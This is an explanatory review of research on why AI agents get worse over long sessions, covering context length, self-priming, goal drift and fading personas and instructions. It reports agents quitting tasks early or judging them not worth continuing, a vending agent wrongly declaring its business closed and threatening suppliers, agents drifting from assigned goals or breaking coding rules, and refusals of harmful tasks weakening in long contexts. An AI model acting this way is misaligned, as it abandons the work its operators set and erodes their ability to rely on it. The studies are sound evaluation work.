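Showing agents a limit can help them and doesn't always make them hurry, so hiding it isn't always best. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes agents that can see how many tool calls they have left. They changed strategy depending on how many remained, and got better results with fewer resources. In examples with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a web-research benchmark, an agent without this information kept running direct searches until it ran out of calls, then answered incorrectly.

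Agents are more often too optimistic than too cautious. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents in four environments to predict how much more they would need to spend and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. Stopping early would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in the failed runs.

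Wording seems to matter as well. Cursor (2025), which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, once told OpenAI's Codex model to preserve tokens and not be wasteful. The model became less willing to take on ambitious tasks and sometimes stopped, saying it didn't think the task was "worth continuing". This is an anecdote without counts, but it involves a different company's model and a different kind of cue, since an explicit instruction to save tokens isn't priming.

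Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta feature that lets developers give several newer models, including Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, a token countdown. The developer sets a number of tokens for a whole task, and the model receives a running count of what remains. The stated purpose is to help the model prioritise and finish gracefully. Cognition complained about this behaviour, but here the developer has asked for it and the limit is meant to be real.

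### Neither pressure nor imitation

Devin's tendency to wrap up early is consistent with context pressure, which should make an agent worse as the session gets longer. But if context pressure were the cause, the same amount of text should do the same harm whatever the window size. If Cognition's account is accurate, it didn't, because a larger window restored normal behaviour even though the extra space went unused.

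Implicit priming explains this better, because a few digits in the context changed what the model did, with no instruction to hurry and almost no change in length. Priming also predicts that the effect doesn't need a long history, so a counter that falsely showed 5,000 tokens remaining should make an agent wrap up even at its third step. Replaying a session with different stated budgets could test this.

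Yet this case doesn't fit the main form of priming, in which the model copies its own earlier output. The first shortcut in a session had no earlier shortcut to imitate, and the cue was the API's counter, not something the model wrote. Healing the history shouldn't help, because it would leave the counter unchanged. The model appears to have drawn a conclusion about its situation and acted on it, as its training encouraged it to do. We can call this priming in the broad sense, because the content of the context is responsible, but it needs a different remedy from copied mistakes.

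The distinction also affects where the dumb zone should begin. If agents get worse because they think they are running out of room, it should begin at some percentage of the window, and so at a higher token count in a larger window. If the number of tokens itself is the cause, it should begin at the same count whatever the window size. HumanLayer's two warnings, one a percentage and the other a fixed count, therefore imply different causes. An agent that hurries at 150,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window, but not at the same count in a million-token window, is probably responding to the limit.

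## Agents that fail while their context stays short

A harness can keep the context from growing by dropping the oldest messages. Performance still kept falling in studies that used a simulated business, short artificial tasks and repairs to web applications, so context growth can't be the only reason agents get worse. However, some of the decline in these studies has nothing to do with length or imitation.

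### A vending business with a fixed memory

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had nine models run a simulated vending-machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers on the web, order goods by email, and set prices. It also has to tell a second agent, which stands in for a human or robot helper, to stock the machine and collect the cash. Each task is simple, but the agent has to keep doing them all for months of simulated time.

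In most of the experiments, the model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, well below the 100,000 to 2 million tokens the models could accept. The agent could also save notes and look them up later. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Every model stopped selling, on average, before its runs ended. The table compares the average day sales stopped with the average day the memory filled up and the context stopped growing.

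| Model | Memory full (day) | Sales stop (day) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context had stopped growing, so growth is a poor explanation for its eventual failure. Backlund and Petersson conclude that models generally fail well after the memory is full, but only four of the nine models did. Three others stopped selling within a week of the memory filling. Length may not be responsible even in those three cases, because the harness starts deleting old messages once the memory is full, and the agent may lose a supplier's address or the details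 of an order.

The paper also reports a correlation of only 0.167 between the two dates across the nine models. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is about 0.81, and that model's row may come from a single run, since its average and worst results are identical. Even the higher figure isn't good evidence for context pressure, because a model that does little each day will fill its memory late and will probably also take longer to reach its first serious mistake.

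A late failure doesn't prove that 30,000 tokens are harmless. If a context of that size made every day's work slightly more likely to go wrong, the decisive mistake could come one day after the memory filled or 51 days after. Testing this requires comparing different memory caps. Backlund and Petersson tried 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens with GPT-4o mini, and the agents with more memory did worse. This supports context pressure only weakly, because each setting had just five runs and the model's results varied widely. A larger memory also keeps old mistakes and outdated statements in the context for longer, so priming and interference would produce the same result. Even the agents with 10,000 tokens got worse over time.

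### How the runs broke down

Most failures began when the agent tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived. A supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to stock the goods. They sometimes arrived later in the day, so the helper reported them missing. The agent only had to wait or check again, but it often tried to solve a problem that didn't exist.

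In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent also misread the rules and concluded that it would fail after ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime. Whenever it didn't call a tool, the harness prompted it to continue its mission, and it replied that there was no business left to run.

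Claude 3.5 Haiku emailed a supplier every day about goods that had already arrived. It had checked the inventory once, before the delivery. It threatened legal action, first with 30 days' notice and finally with one second's notice.

These messages look like priming, since each one resembles the last and goes a little further. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with Backlund and Petersson, one of the hosts similarly suggests that the model in the Sonnet run became chaotic because it kept trying to quit and kept seeing the charge, perhaps 30 times.

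Another possible explanation is a carried-over error, a mistake that stays in the context or the files as a supposed fact. Later steps then go wrong even if the model handles them correctly given that fact, whereas in priming the mistake makes the model more likely to make new mistakes. An agent whose history includes the claim that its business is closed has a reason to object to each new charge, even if it copies nothing. This can explain why Haiku kept writing to the supplier, but it explains the capital letters and the one-second deadline less naturally.

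The worst run with o3-mini is a better candidate for priming. The model began to write that it was moving to the next day without calling the tool, and repeated this in almost the same words for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Each exchange takes roughly 35 tokens, so if they were all alike, they came to about 23,000 tokens. The context therefore probably still included some of the model's earlier, correct tool calls, but the model followed its recent bad examples instead.

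A run with Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, fits a carried-over error better than priming. At message 245, the model declared that the business had failed, and it was still producing despairing messages more than 700 messages later. It then started to write its replies as a story about itself, noticed the date on an old email, and worked out that the goods had arrived. After that, it stocked the machine and made some sales. Despite hundreds of gloomy messages, the model recovered when it corrected its mistake about the delivery, although the change of style may have helped.

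All of this comes from reading transcripts, so it can't show how much the earlier messages contributed.

### Newer models last the full year

Breakdowns like these seem to be much rarer now. In the Latent Space interview, Andon Labs' founders say of the benchmark's second version that earlier models broke down, but current ones survive the full simulated year every time. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each score is an average of five runs, and the agent also has to deal with difficulties such as dishonest suppliers. An online summary, *Vending-Bench* (2026), says that a run lasts 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that the context is capped at about 69,000 tokens.

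TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* lists final balances of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports a record average of $11,182 for Opus 5, but that figure is from a competition between agents, so it isn't comparable with the other three.

Long sessions therefore don't inevitably cause the breakdowns seen in early 2025. It is unclear why these became rarer, because the models, the harness and the cap all changed. A final balance can't show whether an agent's decisions got worse during the year, because a business with good suppliers and sensible prices might stay profitable even if the agent pays less attention to it.

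The balance also partly measures business skill. In a conference talk on *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) reported that the newer Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7. He thought this was probably because Anthropic had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills.

### The same steps presented in three ways

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of context length, using 10,664 runs across nine models. In each run, the model is told to track account balances, follow a variable through a series of assignments, or apply a series of edits to a short text, and then report the result. Mittal presented the same instructions in three ways.

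| Condition | What the model receives | Slope | Success at 32 steps if it is 80% at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One instruction per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 41% |
| Compressed | The same turns, but with a brief record of the state and a shortened history | −0.69 | 20% |
| Single turn | All the instructions at once | −0.40 | 45% |

The slope shows how much success falls each time the number of steps doubles. At −0.44, each doubling cuts the odds of success by about a third, and at −0.69 it halves them. The last column is illustrative and gives all three conditions the same starting point. In the experiment, the single-turn condition started lower, and the natural condition did best at every length.

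Success fell faster with the compressed history than with the full one, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. The result is a reason not to cut an agent's history carelessly. But compression also removed useful working, as Mittal acknowledges in the discussion of related research, so the shorter history may have helped slightly while the loss of this working hurt more. The contexts were also too short to show what happens at 100,000 tokens, since 32 brief instructions and replies probably come to a few thousand at most.

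The difference between the natural and single-turn slopes could easily be due to chance. A single turn has no earlier replies to copy, so priming could make the slopes differ. But the lack of a clear difference is at most weak evidence against priming, because the slopes measure success on the whole task, and such scores mostly can't detect self-conditioning.

The models are also far behind the best of late 2026. The three commercial models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, and the open ones ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3.

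### A sudden drop after eight steps

Mittal's fourth task is closer to real agent work. The agent has to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool that reveals one link at a time, so it can't plan the whole route in advance. The table shows the success rates of the three largest models.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
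| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time over 8 steps. If the chance of an error per step were constant, it should succeed about 76% of the time over 16 steps, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. The success rates look like multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 attempts and is imprecise, but all three models did worse over 16 steps than their results over 8 would predict.

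Performance may therefore be getting worse as these runs go on. Across the study, 21% of runs contained a turn that the software couldn't read as a valid action, and this happened more often on longer tasks. Perhaps one malformed tool call makes the next more likely, as may have happened with o3-mini. But longer runs also offer more chances to make a malformed call, and the overall figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Mittal's compressed and single-turn conditions don't either, because they were used only for the other three tasks.

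### Falling accuracy without new mistakes

Across the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. The constant-error baseline predicts no such fall if each step is scored independently of earlier errors. But Mittal notes that in these tasks, a single misapplied edit makes all later answers wrong, however well the model reasons from then on.

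Suppose a model makes a new error on 2% of its steps throughout a 30-step task, and every error makes all the later steps wrong. The share of correct answers at step $t$ is then $0.98^t$, which averages 90% over the first ten steps and 60% over the last ten. This 30-point drop is about twice the size of Mittal's, although the model's rate of new errors stays constant and it copies nothing from earlier steps.

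Mittal describes the fall as an increase in hazard, which normally means the chance of a first error among runs that have not yet made one. But average accuracy in the last third also includes runs that went wrong much earlier. To show that the models had become more error-prone, Mittal would have to count only first errors, as Serval did with the ledger, or judge each step against the model's own previous state, as Sinha and colleagues did.

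### A projection that doesn't follow

Mittal also estimates how often agents would succeed on tasks of different lengths. The stated method is to raise the average reliability per step, 0.61, to the power of the number of steps. The paper gives success rates of 0.42 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100, but $0.61^8$ is about 0.02 and $0.61^{100}$ is practically zero.

No other single per-step reliability fits both success rates, because a rate of 0.42 at 8 steps requires about 0.90 and a rate of 0.24 at 100 steps requires about 0.986.

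A likely explanation is that the calculation raised each model's reliability on each task to the power of the number of steps, then averaged the results. For example, three models with reliabilities of 0.999, 0.90 and 0.20 average 0.70. Their average success rate would be 47% at 8 steps and 30% at 100, whereas $0.70^8$ is only 6%. Almost all of the success at 100 steps would come from the nearly perfect model. If this is what happened, 0.24 doesn't mean that a typical agent would complete a quarter of its 100-step tasks. Mittal has released the code and data, so readers should be able to check. Until someone does, the projected figures shouldn't serve as estimates of how real agents perform.

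### More repairs at a similar context length

*ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on more realistic work. Each agent receives a web application with some features removed, along with a working copy that it can use through a browser. It can't see the working copy's code, so it has to learn how the missing features behave by using the copy, then rebuild them. The features depend on one another, so in a project-planning application, for example, a user has to log in before creating a board, and create a board before adding a card.

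The researchers define restoration depth as the number of missing features the agent must restore. Their test has 300 tasks with depths from 1 to 8, and an agent succeeds only if the whole chain works. The table compares the results at depths 1 and 8 with what we would expect if each repair succeeded independently at the depth-1 rate.

| Model | One repair | Eight repairs, expected | Eight repairs, measured |
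|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 72% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 51% | 32% |
| Average of nine models | 83.4% | 23% | 23.1% |

The constant-error baseline's near-perfect match to the nine-model average is misleading in much the same way as Mittal's projection. Calculating the expected result for each model and then averaging would give a figure higher than 23%. All three of the strongest models did worse than expected.

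However, only 50 tasks had a single repair and only 25 had eight. A perfect score on 50 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of about 93%. If each repair succeeded at that rate, about 56% of the eight-repair tasks would succeed. So Astra's result, at least, could reflect a constant error rate per repair.

Longer tasks also had longer contexts. The median prompt grew from 47,500 tokens at depth 1 to 107,500 at depth 8, although the harness began to drop old turns once the history exceeded 150,000 tokens. Most of this growth happened by depth 4, but scores kept falling after that. Kim and colleagues then grouped the runs by average prompt size per step. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded at each depth.

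| Repairs | Prompts of 40,000–80,000 tokens | Prompts of 80,000–120,000 tokens | Prompts of 120,000–200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 77.1% | 58.9% | 68.8% |
| 3 | 65.0% | 43.4% | 33.9% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 48.1% | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| 6 | 46.4% | 30.1% | 25.4% |
| 7 | 45.3% | 30.0% | 23.2% |
| 8 | 24.2% | 22.5% | 23.1% |

Success falls sharply with depth in every column. It drops by 58 points even in the column with the shortest prompts, so context length can't explain the whole decline.

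Length might still matter, however. In the same table, runs with longer prompts succeeded less often at most depths. With three repairs, for example, the success rate fell from 65.0% to 33.9% as prompts got longer. This is consistent with context pressure, but harder tasks may also force an agent to read more, in which case difficulty would explain the longer prompts as well as the failures.

Kim and colleagues checked this by comparing runs on the same task and found that longer prompts were associated with slightly better results (a correlation of 0.11). But the comparison pools nine models, and a stronger model may do better partly because it looks at more, which also makes its prompts longer. Astra, for example, checked its own version of the application about twice as often as any other model. A fairer test would compare many runs of one model on one task.

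### Less checking for each repair

The agents' behaviour suggests that they also did worse because they investigated each missing feature less. An agent facing eight repairs took only about twice as many steps as one facing a single repair (251 instead of 124). For each missing feature, it looked at the working copy about 8 times instead of 35, and at its own version about 7 times instead of 28. Some of this reduction is reasonable, because one look can be enough to understand several features. But the agents also left 23% of the files they should have changed untouched, up from 12%.

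Only one of these repair runs reached the limit of 1,000 steps, and none reached the token limit, so the agents weren't short of room. Devin similarly settled for quick fixes with plenty of space left. However, Kim and colleagues don't report any messages in which the agents expressed concern about space, and the agents may have judged the work finished.

In a harder version of the test, Astra, Opus 5 and Sol had to rebuild twelve whole applications. Astra then classified 977 failures. In 59% of them, the agent had never observed the missing behaviour in the working copy. If Astra's classification is reliable, most of these failures came from incomplete exploration. An agent can fail this way without copying a mistake, though it might be copying its own habit of exploring only briefly.

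ProgramDistill can't show whether an agent gets worse during a session, because it compares small tasks with large ones, not early repairs with late ones. Its scoring also lets an error in one feature cause later features to fail. To check whether a user can edit a card, the test first replays the login and the creation of the board. If the login is broken, the editing test fails too, even if the agent rebuilt editing correctly.

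### Correcting the fact or removing the messages

In all three studies, late work differs from early work in ways that capping the context doesn't remove. The agent may carry over a false fact, have harder work left to do, or have more of its own bad examples to copy. Because a false fact and bad examples need different corrections, replaying the same run with each correction could show which one caused the failure.

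If a false fact is causing the failures, correcting it should help even if all the bad messages stay in the history, as a corrective note did in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment. If the model is instead copying its earlier messages, it should keep failing after the correction and improve only when those messages are removed.

The shortest Sonnet run would be a good place to try this. Someone could restart it just after the model declared the business closed and add one line saying that the business is still open, the fee is normal and the goods have arrived. If the agent went back to selling snacks, the false beliefs would probably be the main problem. If it still wrote to the FBI, its earlier messages would be the more likely cause.

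## Goals, refusals and manner over long contexts

The vending agent that wrote to the FBI had some facts wrong and had stopped pursuing the goal its operators gave it. A long session might also lead an agent to carry out a request it would have refused at the start, or to lose the tone its instructions call for.

### Refusals after 200,000 tokens of padding

In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues added padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether agents refuse harmful requests. The benchmark uses simulated tools and includes harmless tasks to test whether the agent can still do the work. They used the easiest versions, which give step-by-step instructions. The table shows the results when they placed random tokens after the task, increasing the padding from zero to 200,000 tokens (less for DeepSeek and GPT-5, which have smaller context windows).

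| Model | Context window | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | 80% → 40% | About 5% → nearly 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell to zero | About 80% → 40% or 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell by 10 points | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further | Very high throughout |

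Grok has two final figures because the paper's abstract gives about 10%, but its main text says the rate halved. Most of Grok's loss of ability came between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, within the first 5% of its advertised window.

More refusals don't necessarily mean better judgement. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often but also got much worse at harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. Grok refused less often, but its score on harmful tasks also dropped sharply, so it didn't complete more of them.

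The padding contained none of the model's own work, so the model had no mistakes of its own to copy. Context pressure is therefore the more natural explanation for the lost ability. But random tokens are unusual input, like the thousands of spaces in Du and colleagues' experiment. On harmful tasks, they hurt GPT-4.1-nano's performance more than the same amount of fiction or Wikipedia text. Padding made of other task descriptions hurt it most, perhaps because those tasks competed with the real one. The kind of padding made little difference for Grok, but Grok refused so many of these tasks that its score had little room to vary.

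Both models also got worse faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. A long agent session is more like the first case, because the user's request stays near the start while the history grows after it.

Context pressure predicts worse output, but not whether a model will refuse more or less often. These results are a poor basis for predicting how an untested model will behave, so it makes sense to test refusals at the context lengths an agent will reach.

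### Trading agents with two conflicting goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's departure from its assigned goal over time, in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals required buying different shares. In some runs, the agent received emails and news articles that encouraged it to pursue the other goal but didn't order it to switch. In others, the system prompt told it to pursue profits first and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size.

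The main drift score compares the agent's purchases with those in an undisturbed run. If the agent puts 60% of its available money into the right shares, compared with 80% in the undisturbed run, the score is 0.2.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, pressure alone produced scores of 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling the agent to ignore everything except its goal reduced drift considerably. Returning to an earlier goal was harder, even with these stronger instructions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, however, it sometimes failed to sell shares it should have sold. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell between these two models.

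Arike and colleagues tested whether length caused the drift by replacing the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower than after the real history, and it barely increased as the filler grew. The only exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell old shares. So for these models, most of the drift came from the content of the history.

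It is less clear which part of the history caused the drift. The filler removed the agent's earlier trades, which it might have copied, but also statements about the old goal, which might have competed with the current one. In a second test, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages and replaced everything the agent had said and done with a meaningless sentence. Drift scores rose with the number of these sentences. This looks like copying, because an agent that repeats the meaningless sentence makes no trades and gets the maximum score. But copying nonsense is different from adopting a goal, and most correlations with the models' original drift were not statistically significant. The researchers call the result "only suggestive evidence".

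### Taking over a weaker agent's history

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models. Under pressure alone, these models barely drifted from the profit goal over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini for ten more steps after it had drifted, either under pressure or after a goal switch.

In another test, each model pursued profits for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions, without announcing the change, and the model continued from its own history. The table shows which models consistently returned to the assigned goal or, in the last column, adopted the new one.

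| Model | GPT-4o mini's history, pressure | GPT-4o mini's history, switch after 16 steps | GPT-4o mini's history, switch after 32 steps | Own history, goal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No | No | No | Mostly |
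| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

The first three columns probably overstate how much the models copied, because of how Menon and colleagues measured drift:

$$GD = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{S - M}{T}$$

Here $S$ is the money in shares that suit the goal, $M$ the money in shares that don't, and $T$ the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, the score is the fraction of the budget in the wrong shares. An agent that inherits $90 of wrong shares and $10 of right ones has a score of 0.90. If it then receives $20 and invests all of it correctly, its score is still 0.75, even though it has made no bad purchases.

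In the 32-step test, most models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt included an explicit instruction to use the whole budget, including shares the agent already held. That is a fair description, but an agent can leave an old mistake in place without copying it. Pakhomov and colleagues' agents had a similar problem when the wrong value was still in the grid.

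Qwen3-235B and Gemini without thinking are clearer cases of priming. After taking over from the pressured agent, they generally made decisions that increased the drift further. Leftover shares are also a less likely explanation for the reversal test results, because nearly every run followed one goal or the other completely. Still, when the context contains 15 steps of profit-seeking under a system prompt about emissions, it may be unclear which goal the model is supposed to follow.

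Most models drifted more after 32 steps than after 16. Length could be the cause, but the longer history also contained more examples to copy.

The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents were told to put insured patients first but were pressured to rank patients by severity instead. When models continued sessions in which GPT-4o mini had drifted under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. After a goal switch, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini without thinking failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the task is simpler. It may also help that an agent can correct the whole queue by sorting it again, whereas a trader has to decide to sell.

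### Coding rules that conflict with comments

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents running on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs per condition. The agents received 12 tasks in random order, so the later tasks were no harder on average. A file of standing instructions contained a rule, and in some runs the code included comments with arguments against it.

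In one experiment, the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check, while the comments argued for checking again. GPT-5 mini never or almost never broke the rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke it in every run. The other two models rarely broke it. In another experiment, the rule was to keep user records in full instead of anonymising them. GPT-5 mini followed this rule when the comments were absent and broke it almost every time when they were present.

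The number of tasks was the same with and without comments, so length can't explain that difference. The rise over the session is harder to interpret, because by the ninth task the agent had both read more objections and broken the rule more often. The rise may come from the accumulated arguments, or from the agent copying its own earlier code. The comments were explicit arguments, so their direct effect isn't implicit priming.

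These agents also mostly drifted towards more security or privacy, which some users would welcome. In one exception, Grok Code Fast 1 broke a privacy rule when comments argued for more useful data.

Violations also rose in one pair of experiments that had no hostile comments. As the session went on, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 became less likely to follow a rule telling them to write test passwords directly into the code. In a second check, an LLM looked for deliberate violations and found none, so the models may have lost track of the rule.

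### Instructions and characters that fade

Earlier research had found that models also drift from their instructions in much shorter conversations. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. For example, one might be told to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. Within eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less closely and began to follow the other copy's, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages.

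Li and colleagues suspected that the model was paying less attention to its system prompt. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, they found an attention head whose share of attention on the prompt fell from turn to turn but stayed almost constant while the model was writing a reply. If attention were just spreading over more tokens, the share should have fallen during replies too. This measurement shows only that attention to the prompt and adherence to it declined together. But when they increased the larger model's attention to the prompt, it followed the prompt better, though it also became somewhat less accurate in general. This makes a causal link more plausible.

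These models are now old, but *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in seven newer ones, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers assigned each model fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, and continued the conversations for more than 100 rounds. The longest conversation took about 110,000 tokens, well within that model's 262,000-token window. The models gradually acted less like the characters and more as they do without an assigned character. This happened faster when users asked for things like recipes and travel plans than when users interviewed the character.

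If a model mainly copied its own earlier replies, its character should have become more stable, because by round 50 the history contained dozens of replies in that character. Something else must have weakened it, perhaps because the instruction lost influence or the model returned to the manner it learned in training. Priming could still explain why interviews slowed the decline, since they kept producing strong examples of the character.

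Models playing a character at first refused fewer unsafe requests than ordinary models did, but they refused more of them as the character faded. In the interviews, they also refused more harmless requests.

Drift may not continue indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that it levelled off in rewriting tasks and in simulated conversations with users, and that reminders of the goal reduced it.

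### The subject of a conversation and its length

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared different kinds of conversation by measuring a model's activations, the internal numbers computed as it processes text. They recorded the average activations of three open models answering as usual and while playing up to 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost. The difference between the usual average and the average over the roles is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its default character.

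Another LLM then played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their default when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The turn limit was the same for all four subjects, so the subject predicted drift better than the number of turns did.

The latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Some of this may only reflect differences in subject, such as between a bug and grief. The user's messages also depend on what the model said earlier. Still, the coding conversations did not drift as others did, which suggests that length was not the main cause.

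In one conversation, by contrast, the model's conduct improved over time. The model was first assigned an unethical role, which took it far from its default. The user then asked more ordinary practical questions, which gradually brought the model back to its usual range, and it began to refuse some harmful requests.

In a separate test, models further from their default position on the axis were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But none of the three models was a frontier model, and all ran without thinking. Fifteen turns of coding advice are also very different from hours of coding with tools, so the results aren't evidence that a coding agent's character stays stable over a long session.

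### Whether hurried text makes an agent hurry

If priming extends to manner, a history full of terse, apologetic or hurried messages should lead the agent to write more of them, and perhaps to do worse work. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

The closest evidence that a repeated manner reinforces itself is the chatbot that picked up its partner's style. Some of the models in Sinha and colleagues' study also copied the form of their own earlier replies. But this doesn't always happen, since the fictional characters faded despite many replies in the same style.

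Even if an agent copies a hurried tone, it might write shorter messages and still test its code just as carefully. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts when it assumed it was near its context limit, but this doesn't show that a hurried tone makes an agent less careful, because the shortcuts probably had a different cause.

An agent that has apologised five times has usually also failed five times. To separate the effect of its tone from that of its failures, researchers would have to rewrite the apologies neutrally, keep the facts and length the same, and compare what the agent does next.

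## Fresh sessions, summaries and inherited files

Almost every explanation for why agents get worse in long sessions predicts that a restart will help. Even a real recovery after a restart therefore doesn't prove that a full context caused the problem, though developers often treat it as proof. For example, a developer might close a session in which the agent has failed to fix a bug for two hours, write a short brief and start a new session that fixes the bug in ten minutes.

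### Why a restart proves so little

A restart removes tokens, outdated statements and failed attempts all at once. It also resets any count of remaining tokens, which may be what made Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurry. The brief gives the new agent the whole task in one message instead of in pieces over two hours, and that alone tends to improve results. It can also include what the developer learned in that time. If it says that the bug isn't in the parser, the new agent has information that the old one lacked.

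Some recoveries after a restart are luck. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of bug in half of its attempts, whatever its context contains. Developers mostly restart after failures, so the half of restarts that succeed will all look like recoveries. Measuring whether restarting helped requires a comparison with continued copies of the old sessions, which developers hardly ever run.

Other remedies are more informative because they remove less.

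| Remedy | Agent's own earlier messages | Old tool output | Knowledge of what failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart with a written brief | Gone | Gone | Only what the brief mentions |
| Compaction | A summary replaces them | A summary replaces most of it | Only what the summary mentions |
| Masking old tool output | Stay | Placeholders replace it | Mostly stays |
| Deleting failed attempts | Only the failed ones go | Goes with the failed attempts | Gone, unless a note replaces it |

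All four shorten the context and leave the files on disk unchanged. Comparing any of them with the full history therefore can't separate the effects of length and content, but comparing them with each other might. Masking is particularly useful for this comparison because it removes file contents and logs but keeps the agent's reasoning and commands. If an agent gets worse by copying its own messages, masking should help less than a summary.

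Deleting failed attempts removes examples that could prime the agent, but it may then try the same thing again. Pakhomov and colleagues' agents did better with a visible mistake and a note correcting it than with a cleaned history. Replacing each failed attempt with a one-line note might give most of the benefit of both approaches, since the note records the failure without leaving the failed code as an example.

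### Masking compared with summarising

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer et al., 2025) compared masking with LLM-written summaries in software-engineering agents. Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8% of its tasks with masking and 53.8% with summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 35.6% with masking and 36.0% with summaries, but with thinking turned on, masking was five points ahead. Masking was also consistently the cheapest option, and *MatClaw* (Zhang and Yakobson, 2026) reports that it halved the cost.

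If agents failed mainly because they copied their earlier messages, the summaries should have performed better. But a summary can also lose a detail that the agent needs, which may have cancelled out the benefit of removing bad examples. I think the result is mild evidence against strong priming on tasks like these. We can't learn much from it about the effect of context length, because both methods shorten the context.

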